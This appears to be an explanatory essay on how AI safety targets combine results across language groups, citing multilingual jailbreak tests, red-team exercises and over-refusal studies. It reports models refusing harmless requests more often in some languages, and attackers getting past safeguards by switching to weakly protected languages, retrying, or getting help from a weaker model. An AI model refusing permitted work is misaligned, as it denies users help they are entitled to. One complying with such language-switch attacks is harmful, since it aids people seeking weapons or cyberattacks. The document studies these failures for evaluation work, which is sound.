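# Should AI safety targets protect the worst-served users, even at a cost to average performance?

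## What a safety target measures and how groups are combined

A safety target is a measurable goal for the safe behavior of an AI model, here a large language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train the model towards the target or require the model to meet it before release. A model can be safe and useful for most users but much less so for some, such as speakers of languages with little training data. To judge the model as a whole, a developer has to combine the results for different groups. The rule for doing this, called the aggregation rule, might use the average, the score of the worst-served group, the gap between groups, or a minimum that every group must reach (a floor). These rules often rank two models differently. When they do, the developer has to choose between protecting the worst-served users, with somewhat worse results for others, and accepting a bad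 result for a few in return for a higher average.

### How a developer trains a model to be safe

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, from which it learns language and facts. Most of the safety work comes afterwards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this work for GPT-5 in two stages.

The first stage uses worked examples. The researchers gave a model a sensitive request together with OpenAI's written policy on such requests, and collected its reasoning and answer. Another model judged the answers and filtered out the unsafe ones. The researchers then trained on the remaining examples without the policy text in the request, so that the model learned to reason from the policy without being shown it.

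The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers of its own, each answer receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's earlier models earned their reward for complying with safe requests and refusing unsafe ones, which worked badly when a request could be either. One of the paper's examples is a technical question about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 model answered it in full when the wording was neutral and refused when the wording sounded a little more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. The newer method scores the answer instead of the request. It gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

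$$r = h \cdot s$$

A clearly unsafe answer scores zero, however helpful it is. A refusal is safe but scores low unless it gives a reason and offers the user something else that would help.

### Two opposite errors

Multiplying the two scores makes sense because a model can fail in two ways. It can help with a request it should have refused, an error measured by the unsafe response rate. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) calls this rate the "attack success rate" and defines it as the proportion of harmful responses to harmful requests. The model can also refuse a harmless request, such as a question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. This is over-refusal, and *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) counts evasive, hedged answers to harmless questions as well as outright refusals.

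Measures that reduce unsafe responses tend to increase refusals of harmless requests, and vice versa. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, reports tests of the same model with and without the standing instructions that Anthropic's chat website places before every conversation. The test requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without the instructions, the model gave unsafe responses to 5.33% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the instructions, the unsafe response rate fell to 0.47% and the refusal rate for harmless requests rose to 0.34%.

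That trade gave up little, but in other cases unsafe answers and excessive refusals are both common. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave each of ten models 6,000 prompts based on South Asian culture, spread across 12 languages of the region. Only about half of the answers were safe, while 18.7% were unsafe and 18.4% were refusals, which they interpret as a sign of excessive caution. The rest were too ambiguous to classify.

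Counting only one kind of error can therefore be badly misleading. A model that refused every request would have an unsafe response rate of zero, and so would a model that understood none of them. The second case is a practical problem in languages that models handle poorly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which tested six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, concludes that where comprehension is low, apparent safety is largely a failure to engage with the request. Yoon and colleagues found the reverse problem in Qwen3, one of their four models. Safety training seemed to reduce its usefulness very little in some languages, but only because the safeguards were not working in those languages. Counting an exchange as a success only when the answer is both safe and useful avoids both problems. However, such a score does not distinguish dangerous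 answers from needless refusals, which can harm quite different people.

### Why a model serves some languages worse

Papers usually sort languages into high-resource and low-resource (strong and weak, for short) by how much training data exists. *MPO* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counts English and Chinese as high, Korean and Arabic as medium, and Bengali and Swahili as low. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that "output quality varies by language". Safety also varies, though not always by much. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found safeguards in other languages only slightly weaker than those in English.

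The causes start early in training. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that most of them point to the initial training text, which contains little in weak languages. Whatever the model learns about safety then stays tied to the languages it handles well. The model also splits text into chunks called tokens, and tends to break words from under-represented languages into many small fragments that carry less meaning. Safety training also depends on people judging which of two answers is better, and there are few such judgments from native speakers of weak languages.

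Safety testing has the same weakness, because developers and researchers mostly build tests by translating English ones. Lemofouet and colleagues report that translation shifts meanings and misses harms rooted in the local culture. A model's score in a weak language may therefore be less reliable than its score in English, as well as lower.

A language that AI serves poorly can still have many speakers. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) counted the language models available online for each language. It found as many for Breton, which has about 200,000 speakers, as for Igbo, which has about 31 million, and only one for Chittagonian, which has about 13 million.

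### What goes into a target

To set a target, a developer must decide what counts as a success, which groups to measure, how to combine their results, and what result is good enough. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) shows two approaches. For child safety, the model had to meet "required launch thresholds", which are targets in the strict sense because a model that misses them should not be released. For safety across languages, the card reports the change since the previous model, about a tenth of a percentage point, on a single line, and lists unjustified refusals on a separate line.

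Anthropic's 94.67% is also a single figure for all seven languages, which include Hindi and Korean. If each language supplied an equal share of the requests, a model could get that figure by scoring about 95% in every language, or by scoring 100% in six and 63% in the seventh. Nothing suggests that Fable 5.1 has such a gap, but the average alone cannot rule one out.

### An average needs weights

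"The average" also leaves open what it is an average of. If every user counts the same, a language with few users hardly affects the result. If every language counts the same, a language with few users matters as much as English. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, wrote both versions as one formula. They take the performance of a technology in language *l*, divide it by the best possible performance, and call the result its utility, *u*. Each language then gets a weight *d* that depends on its number of speakers, *n*, and on an exponent τ (tau):

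$$d_l^{(\tau)} = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{l'} n_{l'}^{\tau}} \qquad\qquad M_\tau = \sum_{l} d_l^{(\tau)} \, u_l$$

The total, *M*, runs from 0, where nobody benefits, to 1, where every language has perfect technology. The weights are proportional to the number of speakers when τ = 1 and equal for all languages when τ = 0. Values in between reduce the advantage of languages with more speakers without removing it.

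The choice of τ changes which groups a developer should focus on next. Blasi and colleagues ranked languages by how much an improvement in each would add to the total. Weighting by number of speakers put Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish near the top, though all three were already fairly well served. Intermediate weights favored languages that are both populous and badly served, such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. Weights close to equal favored the languages of very small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

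Researchers have not agreed on a weighting. *GlobalBench* (2023), a project that tracks language technology worldwide, publishes both the speaker-weighted and the language-weighted score. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, weights languages by their number of speakers, explaining that the aim is to measure the benefit to people. Most work does not explain its choice of weights. In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) found that when no model is best in every language, researchers usually choose between models by the plain average across languages, without defending that choice. They argue that equal weights make sense if languages themselves deserve fair treatment, but that a system should be judged by how useful it is to the people who use it if each language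 stands for a group of people.

Weighting by user also has a drawback, because it leaves out speakers of a language who don't use the model. If a model works badly in Igbo, fewer Igbo speakers will use it, so their share of users will understate how many people a better model would help. The target will then give them less weight because the developer served them poorly in the past.

### Four options for two groups

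An invented example shows how the rules disagree. Suppose a model has two groups of users. Group A, 90% of them, speaks a language the model handles well, and group B, the other 10%, speaks one it handles poorly. The developer can release any one of four versions. Each version's score for a group is the percentage of that group's exchanges that are both safe and useful.

| | Group A | Group B | User-weighted average | Language-weighted average | Minimum | Gap |
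|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 95 | 60 | **91.5** | 77.5 | 60 | 35 |
| Option 2 | 93 | 76 | 91.3 | **84.5** | 76 | 17 |
| Option 3 | 84 | 78 | 83.4 | 81 | **78** | 6 |
| Option 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | **0** |

The best figure in each column is in bold. A developer would release option 1 for the best user-weighted average, option 2 for the best language-weighted average, option 3 for the highest minimum (philosophers call this rule maximin), and option 4 for the smallest gap.

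Options 1 and 2 perform almost equally well when every user counts the same. Suppose there are 1,000 exchanges, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. Option 1 fails in 85 of them, with 45 in group A and 40 in group B. Option 2 fails in 87, with 63 in group A and 24 in group B. Switching from option 1 to option 2 therefore prevents 16 failures in group B, lowering its failure rate from 40% to 24%, but adds 18 in group A, raising its rate from 5% to 7%.

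A small change in the weights reverses that result. Group B's weight is 10% by head count, and option 2 has the higher average once that weight exceeds one ninth, about 11%. In the formula of Blasi and colleagues, any τ below about 0.95 gives group B enough weight. With τ at one half, group B's weight is 25%, and option 2 leads by 88.75 to 86.25. A developer could keep using averages and still prefer option 2 by counting speakers who would use a better model as well as those who use the present one.

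Compared with option 2, option 3 gives group B 2 more points and takes 9 from group A. An average would favor option 3 only if group B had more than 81% of the weight, far more than it gets when groups are weighted by head count or languages are weighted equally. Someone who prefers option 3 must therefore think that the position of the worst-served group matters in itself, apart from its effect on the average.

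No weighting of the groups can make option 4 the best. Group B scores 60 under both options 1 and 4, while group A scores 95 under option 1 and only 60 under option 4. Moving from option 4 to option 1 is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one group better off and no group worse off. Option 4 wins on the gap only because the gap measures the difference between the groups' scores, not how high those scores are. The same is true of the Gini coefficient, which *GlobalBench* uses to measure inequality across many languages. It is zero whenever all scores are equal, whether they are all 95 or all 60.

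A floor divides the options into those that pass and those that fail, but does not rank them. With a floor of 70, options 2 and 3 pass and options 1 and 4 fail, so the developer needs another rule to choose between 2 and 3. A floor of 77 would leave only option 3, so the result depends heavily on how the floor is set.

Real models can differ in much the same way as options 1 and 2. Choudhury and Deshpande reanalyzed published results from XTREME, a benchmark that compares models' ability, not their safety, across many languages. On one task, labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on, the model XLM-R averaged 72.6 across languages and the model MMTE averaged 72.3. In its worst language XLM-R scored 15.9, and MMTE scored 43.1.

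## How unequally current models protect their users

Recent safety tests mostly show smaller gaps between languages than the gap between XLM-R's average and worst scores. In the broadest test with human judges, two models' results in other languages were within about 10 to 15% of their English results. But the gaps are much larger for particular kinds of request. The worst-served language, which is sometimes English, depends on the model and on which error the researchers count.

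### Small gaps on average, larger ones for some requests

Government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union ran that test together, with Singapore in the lead. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise: Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The institutes translated prompts from English into nine languages, more than 6,000 prompts in all. The languages were Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set for one language had 699 prompts, including 251 jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Another 148 concerned privacy, and violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property had 100 each. Human annotators judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant to the request.

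The two models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone can download. Both date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the models people use at the end of 2026. The institutes labeled them Model A and Model B without revealing which is which. On average across the languages, 85.1% of Model A's responses and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. No language fell below 80% for Model A or 60% for Model B.

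Those scores combine five kinds of request. Both models were weakest against jailbreaks, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaks. If the developers had set a floor of 60% for every language, both models would have passed on their overall scores, but at least one would have failed if the floor had applied to each kind of request. Averaging over kinds of request can therefore make a floor for every language much less demanding than it sounds.

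The choice of model could also matter more than the language. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by as much as 31 percentage points on one kind of request, far more than the typical gap between Kiswahili and English.

On privacy, the models gave acceptable responses less often in English than in other languages. The English share was about 8% below that of the best-scoring language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B. One English prompt asked how to discreetly work out someone's home address from an IP address, the number that identifies a device on the internet. The model warned that this could be illegal and then outlined how to do it.

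The institutes also had another language model grade the same responses and compared its grades with those of the human annotators. The two disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, most often because the model accepted a harmful answer that began with a warning. The disagreement rate in Japanese was larger than the gap between English and other languages. A developer that relied on the automated grades alone could easily have picked the wrong language as the worst served.

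The human verdicts have limits too. Most languages had few annotators, and the institutes based their results on one run of each test. The Cantonese test left out jailbreaks, which may help explain why Vij and colleagues found no significant gap between Cantonese and English.

### Separating an unsafe model from a hard language

A model may respond unsafely in Swahili because it is unsafe in every language, because the test requests are unusually hard, or because the translator garbled them. The unsafe response rate alone doesn't distinguish these causes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them statistically in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*

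The researchers used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. They collected ten responses to each request from each configuration, 1.9 million in all, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded them as safe or unsafe. Its grades matched those of two human evaluators on 93 to 97% of a sample of 300, although the evaluators read most of the languages through Google Translate.

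The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the models take the place of the pupils and the harmful requests the place of the questions. The probability that model *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *L* is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

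The first bracket describes the model and the second the difficulty of the task:

- θ (theta) is how safe the model is in general.
- δ (delta) is how much safer or less safe this model is in language *L* than in English.
- β (beta) is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ (gamma) is the extra difficulty of the language, the same for every request and every model.
- τ (tau) is any further difficulty that this request has in this language. It has nothing to do with the exponent τ in the weighting formula of Blasi and colleagues.
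- α (alpha) is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. The function σ turns the result into a probability, with zero becoming 50% and larger numbers approaching 100%.

A hypothetical case shows what the separate terms add. Suppose a model has θ = 1, a request has β = −1, and α is 1. In English, the model responds safely with probability σ(2), or 88%. In a language with γ = 0.5, the probability falls to 82%. If the request also has τ = 2 in that language, the probability falls to 38%. One such request among hundreds hardly changes the language's average, but people who make it in that language get an unsafe response more often than not.

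The equation alone does not determine how to divide a language's difficulty between γ and τ, because raising one and lowering the other can give the same predictions. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 requests whose difficulty varied little between languages and held τ close to zero for those requests. They also assumed that most other values of τ were small unless there was clear evidence otherwise.

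The researchers tested their predictive model by leaving out all the results for one language and predicting them from the rest. It gave a safe response a higher probability than an unsafe one 87.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they left out a whole family of models instead, such as all of OpenAI's, that figure was 83.4%, slightly below the 86.3% they got by simply looking up how often other models had failed on the same request in the same language.

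### When English is the worst-served language

English was the least safe of all ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations, which include some models several times at different settings. Counting each model once, at its standard setting, Zhang and colleagues found that English was the least safe in 6 of 16 models.

The 22 configurations consist of all 16 from xAI's Grok family, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. The Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. In the versions that answer without reasoning first, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek's model gave unsafe responses to only about 3% of requests across all languages, so its weakness in English matters much less in practice. OpenAI's models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as most people would expect.

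Poor comprehension could have made the weak languages look safer than they are, so the researchers looked for responses in which Grok had plainly failed to understand the language. These made up 2.2% of the responses in the four languages they checked. Without them, Grok's unsafe response rate was still higher in English (22.3%) than in Javanese (16.1%) or Bengali (12.5%).

A second possibility is that requests first written in English work better in English. To test this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the study with XSafety, a benchmark whose creators had translated it differently, and found English least safe in 22 of 53 configurations. Compared with the first test, this group gained eight of OpenAI's configurations and lost eight of Grok's. So English can be the worst-served language, but which models this is true of depends partly on the requests in the test. The researchers have no explanation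 of the mechanism.

A developer that assumes weak languages are the worst served could therefore focus on the wrong group. If xAI had tried to raise Grok's lowest MultiJail score by working on Swahili, that score would not have changed.

Even after allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17 to 27% in the other seven languages. (These shares exclude the 40 requests used to fix the scale.) The gaps tended to be largest for concrete matters such as theft and weapons, and smaller for discrimination. In weak languages, models were also more likely to give a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. A test that tries each request once can miss unsafe answers that a malicious user could get by asking again.

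Some of the apparent weakness comes from translation errors in the tests. Native speakers rated 945 of the translated requests, in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and judged 40 of them poor or unintelligible. In Bengali, a request to hot-wire a car had become a request to warm one up. Only 43% of the responses to it counted as safe, probably because it gave the models little reason to refuse. Errors like this explain a few extreme values of τ but not the general pattern, since translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

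MultiJail also includes requests that a model should probably answer. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or open to a harmless reading. One asks how to prevent criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A model that refuses such a request is scored as safe even though it hasn't helped the user.

### What safeguards cost users in usefulness

Yoon and colleagues measured that loss of help directly by comparing four models with versions of the same models that had no safety training. A model may answer badly in Thai simply because its Thai is poor, but if both versions write equally poor Thai, any difference between their answers must have another cause.

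The researchers gave both versions 300 harmless requests that look sensitive, such as how to "kill" a running computer program, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then judged which version's answer was more helpful. The Safety Cost in language *L* is the share of comparisons won by the version without safety training:

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{the version without safety training is more helpful} \mid L)$$

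At 50% the two versions are equally helpful. Safety Gain measures what users get in return. It is the fall in the unsafe response rate, *U*, on the harmful requests of MultiJail:

$$\text{Gain}_L = U_L(\text{without safety training}) - U_L(\text{with safety training})$$

The table gives the Safety Cost in English and the average for the five other languages. The last column repeats the comparison using only pairs of answers of similar length, because automated judges may favor longer answers.

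| Model | Cost in English (%) | Cost in other languages (%) | Difference (points) | Difference at similar length (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28.4 | 39.3 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Speakers of other languages fared clearly worse than English speakers with Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, about the same with Llama 3.3, and better with Qwen3. Yoon and colleagues conclude that non-English users consistently fare worse, but that claim is too strong for these four results.

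Safety training can have a "cost" in helpfulness even when the safety-trained version is the more helpful one on balance. Gemma 3's figure of 36.8% is well below 50%, so the safety-trained version still won outside English, though by much less than in English. Part of the reason it won is that the version without safety training did somewhat worse on ordinary tasks. The comparison between languages is therefore more informative than any single figure.

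That comparison is fairly reliable. When the researchers used ordinary, non-sensitive requests, the gap between English and the other languages disappeared for Qwen2.5 and fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma 3. Most of the gap therefore arises where safeguards come into play. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese also checked samples of the automated judge's verdicts. When both the speaker and the judge picked a winner, they agreed 88 to 93% of the time.

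Refusals account for part of the loss. On the hardest set of harmless requests, Gemma 3 refused 22% in English and 53% in Vietnamese. On the two easier sets, the two versions refused at more similar rates, but the safety-trained version's answers often included fewer practical steps and covered less of the subject. A developer that counts only refusals would miss this difference.

### The double penalty

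Yoon and colleagues say that a language suffers a "double penalty" when it has both a lower Safety Gain and a higher Safety Cost than English. Safety training protects its speakers less than it protects English speakers, and it reduces the model's usefulness to them more. This possibility matters to anyone setting a target, because these users would not be getting more safety in exchange for less help, so there would be no trade-off to defend.

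The researchers place most non-English results in this category, but by their published rates for the five languages, it contains 9 of the 20 combinations of model and language, and the two penalties are rarely both large. Gemma 3 accounts for four of the nine. It loses substantial usefulness in these cases, but its Safety Gain is only one to two points lower than in English. Llama 3.3 accounts for three, and its bigger problem is the lack of protection. The safety-trained model gave unsafe responses to 16.2% of harmful requests in Vietnamese and 7.9% in English, while the Safety Cost differed by less than two points.

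Safety Gain can also mislead, because it measures how much safety training changed a model, not how safe the model ended up. Qwen2.5 in Thai is one of the nine, with a gain of 56.8 points against 59.4 in English. Yet the finished model protected Thai speakers better than English speakers, with an unsafe response rate of 3.2% in Thai and 6.7% in English. The gain was smaller in Thai because the version without safety training already gave fewer unsafe responses in Thai than in English.

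Whether Thai speakers are the best-served or worst-served users of Gemma 3 depends on the measure. Of the six languages, Thai had the lowest unsafe response rate, at 3.5%, but also the highest Safety Cost. A maximin rule applied only to unsafe responses would direct the developer's effort to other languages, and a developer that responded by making the model more cautious in every language could make things worse for Thai speakers.

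With Qwen3, English had the highest Safety Cost, at 57.4%, while the other languages ranged from about 44% to 56%. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to weaker safeguards outside English. Korean fits this explanation well, since its Safety Gain was seven points lower than that of English and its unsafe response rate was 10.2%, compared with 6.7% for English. Thai fits less well because its unsafe response rate was the same as that of English.

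A further experiment supports the explanation. The researchers trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model on the same material, except that one copy also received 20,000 English safety examples and the other 20,000 ordinary instructions. The Safety Cost was 57.9% in English and 40 to 44% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. English safety training seems to have had its strongest effects, including side effects, in English.

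### The newest models

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues tested mostly small, fast models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Yoon and colleagues used downloadable models from 2024 and 2025. For current models, developers publish much more about ability in different languages than about safety.

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results for 15 languages on Global-MMLU, a translated version of a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's score in English. A selection:

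| Model | Yoruba | Swahili | Bengali | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.6 | 96.9 | 97.2 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.0 | 94.0 | 95.4 | 96.6 | 98.1 |

The most capable model, Fable 5.2, has almost closed the gap on this test. In Yoruba, the lowest-scoring of the 15 languages, it reaches 98.5% of its English score. Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a small model for high-volume work, reaches only 87.0% in Yoruba, although it loses less than 2% in Spanish. A Yoruba speaker whose bank or clinic runs its chatbot on a small model therefore gets much worse service than one who uses the best model directly. Reporting only the best model's results would hide this difference.

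Even the 98.5% may be slightly too high. Anthropic ran every model at its highest effort level, which everyday use may not match. It also excluded questions that safety filters blocked or that went unanswered, up to 1.7% of the questions behind any score. That is about as large as Fable 5.2's whole gap in Yoruba. If the filters blocked more harmless questions in Yoruba than in English, the table would not show it.

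A model can also know almost as much in Yoruba as in English and still refuse the wrong requests. Published results by language are scarcer for safety than for capabilities. *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with "minimal differences" between seven languages. Results varied much more by topic, and the model failed on more than a quarter of the requests about illegal and controlled substances. The summary for Haiku 5.5 in Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports that the model handled all 300 harmful requests about elections safely and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones, but it gives no figures by language. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists three multilingual benchmarks, all in the chapter on capabilities.

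A small test in languages that models handle less well found much wider safety gaps. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 harmful prompts in each of four West African languages and compared the results with English. The model refused about 90% of the time in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a language with about two million speakers.

These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Faruna detected refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I can't", so a refusal written in Yoruba could count as compliance. The English prompts also asked bluntly how to kill or poison someone, while many of the others presented the request as folklore, history or a scene with a king. Such framing can weaken safeguards in any language. With only 14 prompts, each response shifts the rate by about seven percentage points. The study gives a good reason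 to test these languages properly, but a developer could not base a target on its numbers.

### Groups that tests by language leave out

Researchers can translate a prompt without changing its content, which makes languages convenient groups to compare. But people who share a language can also get very different service. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models performed worse for people who wrote in nonstandard dialects, and others in which safeguards responded differently depending on who the user appeared to be. They also cite work by Im and colleagues (2026) on models that refuse harmless requests involving particular nationalities, religions or minorities. The experiment by Yoon and colleagues treats English as a single group and does not cover dialects such as African American English.

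The wording of the tests also limits the evidence. The institutes wanted accurate translations, and Yoon and colleagues asked native speakers whether the Korean and Chinese prompts read naturally. Users who have little schooling or are still learning English may write quite differently. Some of those learners probably use English because the model is poor in their first language. A table of results by language groups them with other English users under the same high score, even if the model doesn't understand what they write. A developer could raise every language above its floor and still not know how well the model serves these learners.

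## Failures that harm the user and failures that harm everyone

An unsafe response rate counts a dangerous diet plan and help with a weapon as one failure each. But bad advice about self-harm, fasting or medicine mostly hurts the person who asked, while help with a cyberattack hurts people who may never have used the model. This difference affects which aggregation rule makes sense, because someone who needs medical advice asks in a language they know, while an attacker can ask in whichever language gets the model to help.

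Published figures often mix the two kinds of failure. Anthropic's single rate for Claude Fable 5.1 covers both disordered eating and targeted violence. That rate was almost two percentage points below the earlier Claude Opus 5's, mostly because of requests about illegal substances, where even the meaning of "unsafe" is disputable. In one test, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but then described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic, which grades strictly on purpose, counts such details as a failure, though they might protect a drug user from injury.

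An unsafe answer hurts whoever is at risk, which may be the user or other people. A needless refusal hurts the user in either case.

Zhang and colleagues found that models which refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse the other kinds too, so the same training may well reduce both harm to the user and harm to everyone. The developer still has to decide which languages to work on, and that choice can depend on who is harmed.

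### One set of refusal rates, two answers

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in a strong language, which 90% of its users speak, and 80% in a weak language, which the other 10% speak. The developer can afford one improvement, in either language. (All figures are percentages.)

| | Refusals, strong language | Refusals, weak language | User-weighted average | Refusals facing an attacker who can use both |
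|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 99 | 80 | 97.1 | 80 |
| Improve the strong language | 99.9 | 80 | **97.9** | 80 |
| Improve the weak language | 99 | 85 | 97.6 | **85** |

In the case of self-harm, of 1,000 people in crisis who ask for something dangerous, 900 use the strong language and 100 use the weak one. Nine of the 900 and 20 of the 100 now get a dangerous answer. Improving safety in the strong language would prevent about eight of those answers, and improving it in the weak language would prevent five. A developer who wanted the fewest dangerous answers in total would therefore choose the strong language. Speakers of the weak language would still have a one-in-five chance of getting a dangerous answer, compared with one in a thousand for everyone else. Whether that gap is acceptable is a question of justice between users, which more testing cannot settle.

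Now suppose the request is for help with a weapon. An attacker who knows both languages can use the weak one, where the refusal rate is 80%, so the 97.1% average doesn't apply. Improving refusals in the strong language doesn't help, but improving them in the weak one cuts the chance of success on each attempt from 20% to 15%, which makes speakers of both languages safer. Even a developer who cares only about total harm, and not about fairness between languages, should therefore work on the weak language.

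Attackers can also try again. If each attempt were independent, a model with a 99% refusal rate would refuse five attempts in a row 95% of the time, and a model with an 80% rate would do so only 33% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse a particular request every time. But a small difference in single-attempt rates can still become a larger one when an attacker keeps trying.

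Not everyone with a harmful request will look for the weakest language. Let *s* be the share of the potential damage that comes from people who will, and assume that everyone else asks in their own language. If *u* is the unsafe response rate in language *L* and *w* is that language's share of users, the expected damage is proportional to

$$s \cdot \max_L u_L + (1-s)\sum_L w_L\,u_L$$

With the figures above, improving the weak language does more good once *s* exceeds about 6%. That is a low threshold, especially because *s* measures damage rather than the number of people. A few capable attackers could cause most of the damage, and they are probably the most willing to try another language.

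When the weakest language is English, as it often was for xAI's Grok models, an English-speaking attacker does not even need to switch.

### The weakest-link model

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of problem in 1983. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells his example of Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island. Everyone's protection, *G*, therefore equals the smallest individual contribution, *g*:

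$$G = \min\{g_1, g_2, \ldots, g_n\}$$

Protection against failures that harm everyone is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies this idea to computer security and distinguishes three cases. The strength of a city's defenses may depend on the builders' total effort, on the lowest point of the wall, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one. Averaging safety across languages treats safeguards as if they depended on total effort, but an attacker who can choose the language can target the weakest safeguards, so protection depends on the lowest point.

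In the weakest-link case, effort above the lowest point is wasted. But it doesn't follow that the wall should be as high as possible. Once all its parts are level, making it any safer means raising every part at once. If *x* is the common height, *P(x)* the probability that the wall holds, *v* what that is worth to each person and *c* the cost of adding height to each part, the best height satisfies

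$$P'(x)\sum_i v_i = \sum_i c_i$$

The builders should stop adding height when the total benefit to everyone of a little more no longer exceeds the cost of adding it everywhere. For a developer, more protection means spending more money and having the model refuse more harmless requests, so even for weapons there is a point at which protecting the weakest language further is not worth it.

Economists have mostly asked whether separate builders will each do their part. This problem doesn't arise within one company, because the same developer controls the safeguards in every language, but it does arise between companies. An attacker who fails to get past one model's safeguards in any language may turn to another developer's model, so strengthening the safeguards in a weak language helps less if an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is available.

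### Where the model fits badly

Attackers can exploit a model through whichever language has the weakest safeguards. They may not speak that language, but machine translation has made this a much smaller obstacle than it used to be, though a mistranslated technical detail can still make an answer useless.

The answers may also be worse in weak languages. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers more often in weak languages but stayed on topic only about 80% of the time, compared with almost 100% in strong ones. This did not cancel out the weaker safeguards, since their published rates imply that GPT-4 gave harmful, on-topic answers to 18–27% of the harmful requests in each of nine weak languages and to no more than 2% in any strong one. They did not check whether those answers would have worked.

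GPT-4 is an old model, and poor answers now offer much less protection. In an earlier version of Anthropic's table of results by language, five models scored between 53% and 80% as well in Yoruba as in English. The current table uses a different translation of the test, and in it Anthropic reports 98.5% for Fable 5.2. The gap has almost closed in the strongest models, which are the ones an attacker would most like to use.

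Other safeguards remain when the model fails to refuse. Anthropic measured Fable 5.1's refusal rates without the automated filters and monitoring that accompany the model in ordinary use. In a separate test with the cyber safeguards in place, the firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. The testers never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they produced one with help from a weaker model.

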